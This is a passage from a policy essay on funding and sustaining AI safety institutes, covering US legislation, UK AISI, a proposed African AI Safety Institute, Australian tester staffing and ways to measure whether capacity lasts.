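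Congress could make the centre harder to abolish. In June the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But an authorisation only permits the funding, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ceasing to fund it, although the law that created the office has never been repealed.

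Britain's institute has fared better so far. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded UK AISI, and it has continued under two Labour prime ministers, with a new name and a narrower focus on security. A central institute can therefore survive a change of government when both main parties want it. UK AISI's budget plan runs to 2030, but DSIT kept the right to move money away from programmes that underperform.

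### An institute for Africa

Many countries will have an AI safety institute only if they share one. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, written by 25 researchers and practitioners (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), reported that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Only 26.8% of the African states in the data it used showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper proposes an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan that also includes protecting the rights of the people most exposed to harm, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union.

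The tests in African languages are the clearest example of work that richer institutes are unlikely to do for Africa. Suppose a health ministry wants to use a chatbot that answers 99% of medical questions safely in English. If it answers only 90% safely in Hausa, a clinic in northern Nigeria would get ten times as many unsafe answers as the English result implies. A British tester could measure this, but has little reason to prioritize it over work on a cyber range.

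Segun and colleagues also argue that dependence on foreign cloud companies makes it harder for African regulators to manage risks. Huawei planned to invest $430m in African data centres, and Alibaba and Microsoft are expanding there too. A regulator that also relied on the supplier, or on the supplier's home government, for safety advice would be in an even weaker position.

Such an institute would spread expertise across the world while concentrating it within Africa, so it offers something to both sides of the dispute. If it had the same average yearly budget as Australia's institute, about £3.7m, and the African Union's 55 members shared the cost equally, each would pay about £68,000 a year, less than half the top salary below senior level at UK AISI. Equal shares would be unfair to the poorest members, and the budget would be small for work across 55 legal systems and many languages.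 Still, very few of those governments could get as much by spending £68,000 alone.

A new institute in one capital could end up as hard for a hospital in another country to reach as one in London. Segun and colleagues mention that the continent already has computer incident response teams, which help organisations deal with cyber attacks. The institute could train one or two people in each team, since they already know whom to ring at the banks and power companies. Some expertise would also remain in the teams if the institute lost its funding.

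Southeast Asia has a working regional programme in the related field of cyber security. In 2018 Singapore promised S$30m over five years for the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence. That is about £3.5m a year, close to the average annual budget of Australia's AI institute. The centre has trained more than 1,000 officials from across the region in subjects that include handling incidents and the rules for how states should behave online.

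That is good evidence of reach, because governments with small cyber teams sent people and kept sending them. Attendance doesn't show whether those officials still work on cyber security, or whether their agencies now handle attacks they would once have needed help with. The centre has also relied heavily on one host government. An African institute that relied on a single donor would take a bigger risk, because that donor might have no stake in the region. The regional hubs for satellite data lasted best where local partners could raise their own money.

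### Who will do the testing?

Staffing is also a concern in Australia, a richer country that is planning a regulator. After the government announced in November 2026 that AI companies would have to allow independent checks of their models, the Australian Computer Society asked it to set clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. According to Information Age, the society's chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" and how anyone would know that they could do the job.

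The society represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, so it has an interest in formal standards for the profession, but its question is fair. On average, the Australian institute's budget would pay for about 26 people at UK AISI's top rate below senior level if it spent nothing on anything else. If salaries took up a quarter of the budget, which is the most they could account for at UK AISI, it could afford six or seven. Those staff would have to test frontier models, advise every regulator that asked and, if the new law gives them the job, assess companies that could face large penalties as a result.

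A company facing such a penalty would question the testers' competence in court. Requirements of the kind the society wants would help answer that challenge, but they should test skill rather than list degrees and certificates. The government could test whether candidates can find the known weaknesses in an old model and the exaggerations in a report about them. This would also let in good testers who learned the work outside a university.

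### How to tell whether it lasted

Most capacity programmes measure what is easiest to count, such as people trained or pounds spent. Better measures would show whether an organisation can still judge AI safety questions after the programme ends.

The simplest measure is the share of specialists still in post after two years. If a quarter leave each year, a programme that places 20 will have about 11 left by then. The programme should also record where the others went, because an engineer who moves from the water regulator to a water company is a loss to the regulator but not to the sector.

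A regulator could also log its AI-related decisions and note which ones its staff made without outside help. Suppose it makes 40 a year, and the number made without help rises from 10 to 30. The rise could mean that staff have become more capable, or only that the helpers have stopped answering. An outside reviewer should therefore reread a sample of the unaided decisions to see whether staff understood the evidence. The regulator should not aim to make all 40 without help, since it would still be sensible to consult UK AISI about something new.

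Publishers of guidance can print a review date on each document and later report how many they reviewed on time. The American board's framework would fail this test, however good its contents are, because the board no longer exists.

GovAI comes closest to publishing the first measure. It gives a figure for former fellows who work in AI governance, but the figure covers only one year and doesn't show who stayed with the same employer. In a few cases, readers can check whether guidance is up to date. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, dates all its editions and updates. The medicines regulator commissioned an independent evaluation of the Airlock, which could cover what its staff learned. The British and American budget plans give amounts and broad purposes, but no figures for retention or for decisions that regulators can now make alone.

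DSIT could ask for some of these figures in return for the extra £120m. UK AISI would report each year how many of its specialists had stayed for two years and where the rest had gone. If many had gone to sector regulators, ministers might reasonably decide to fund more of these moves.
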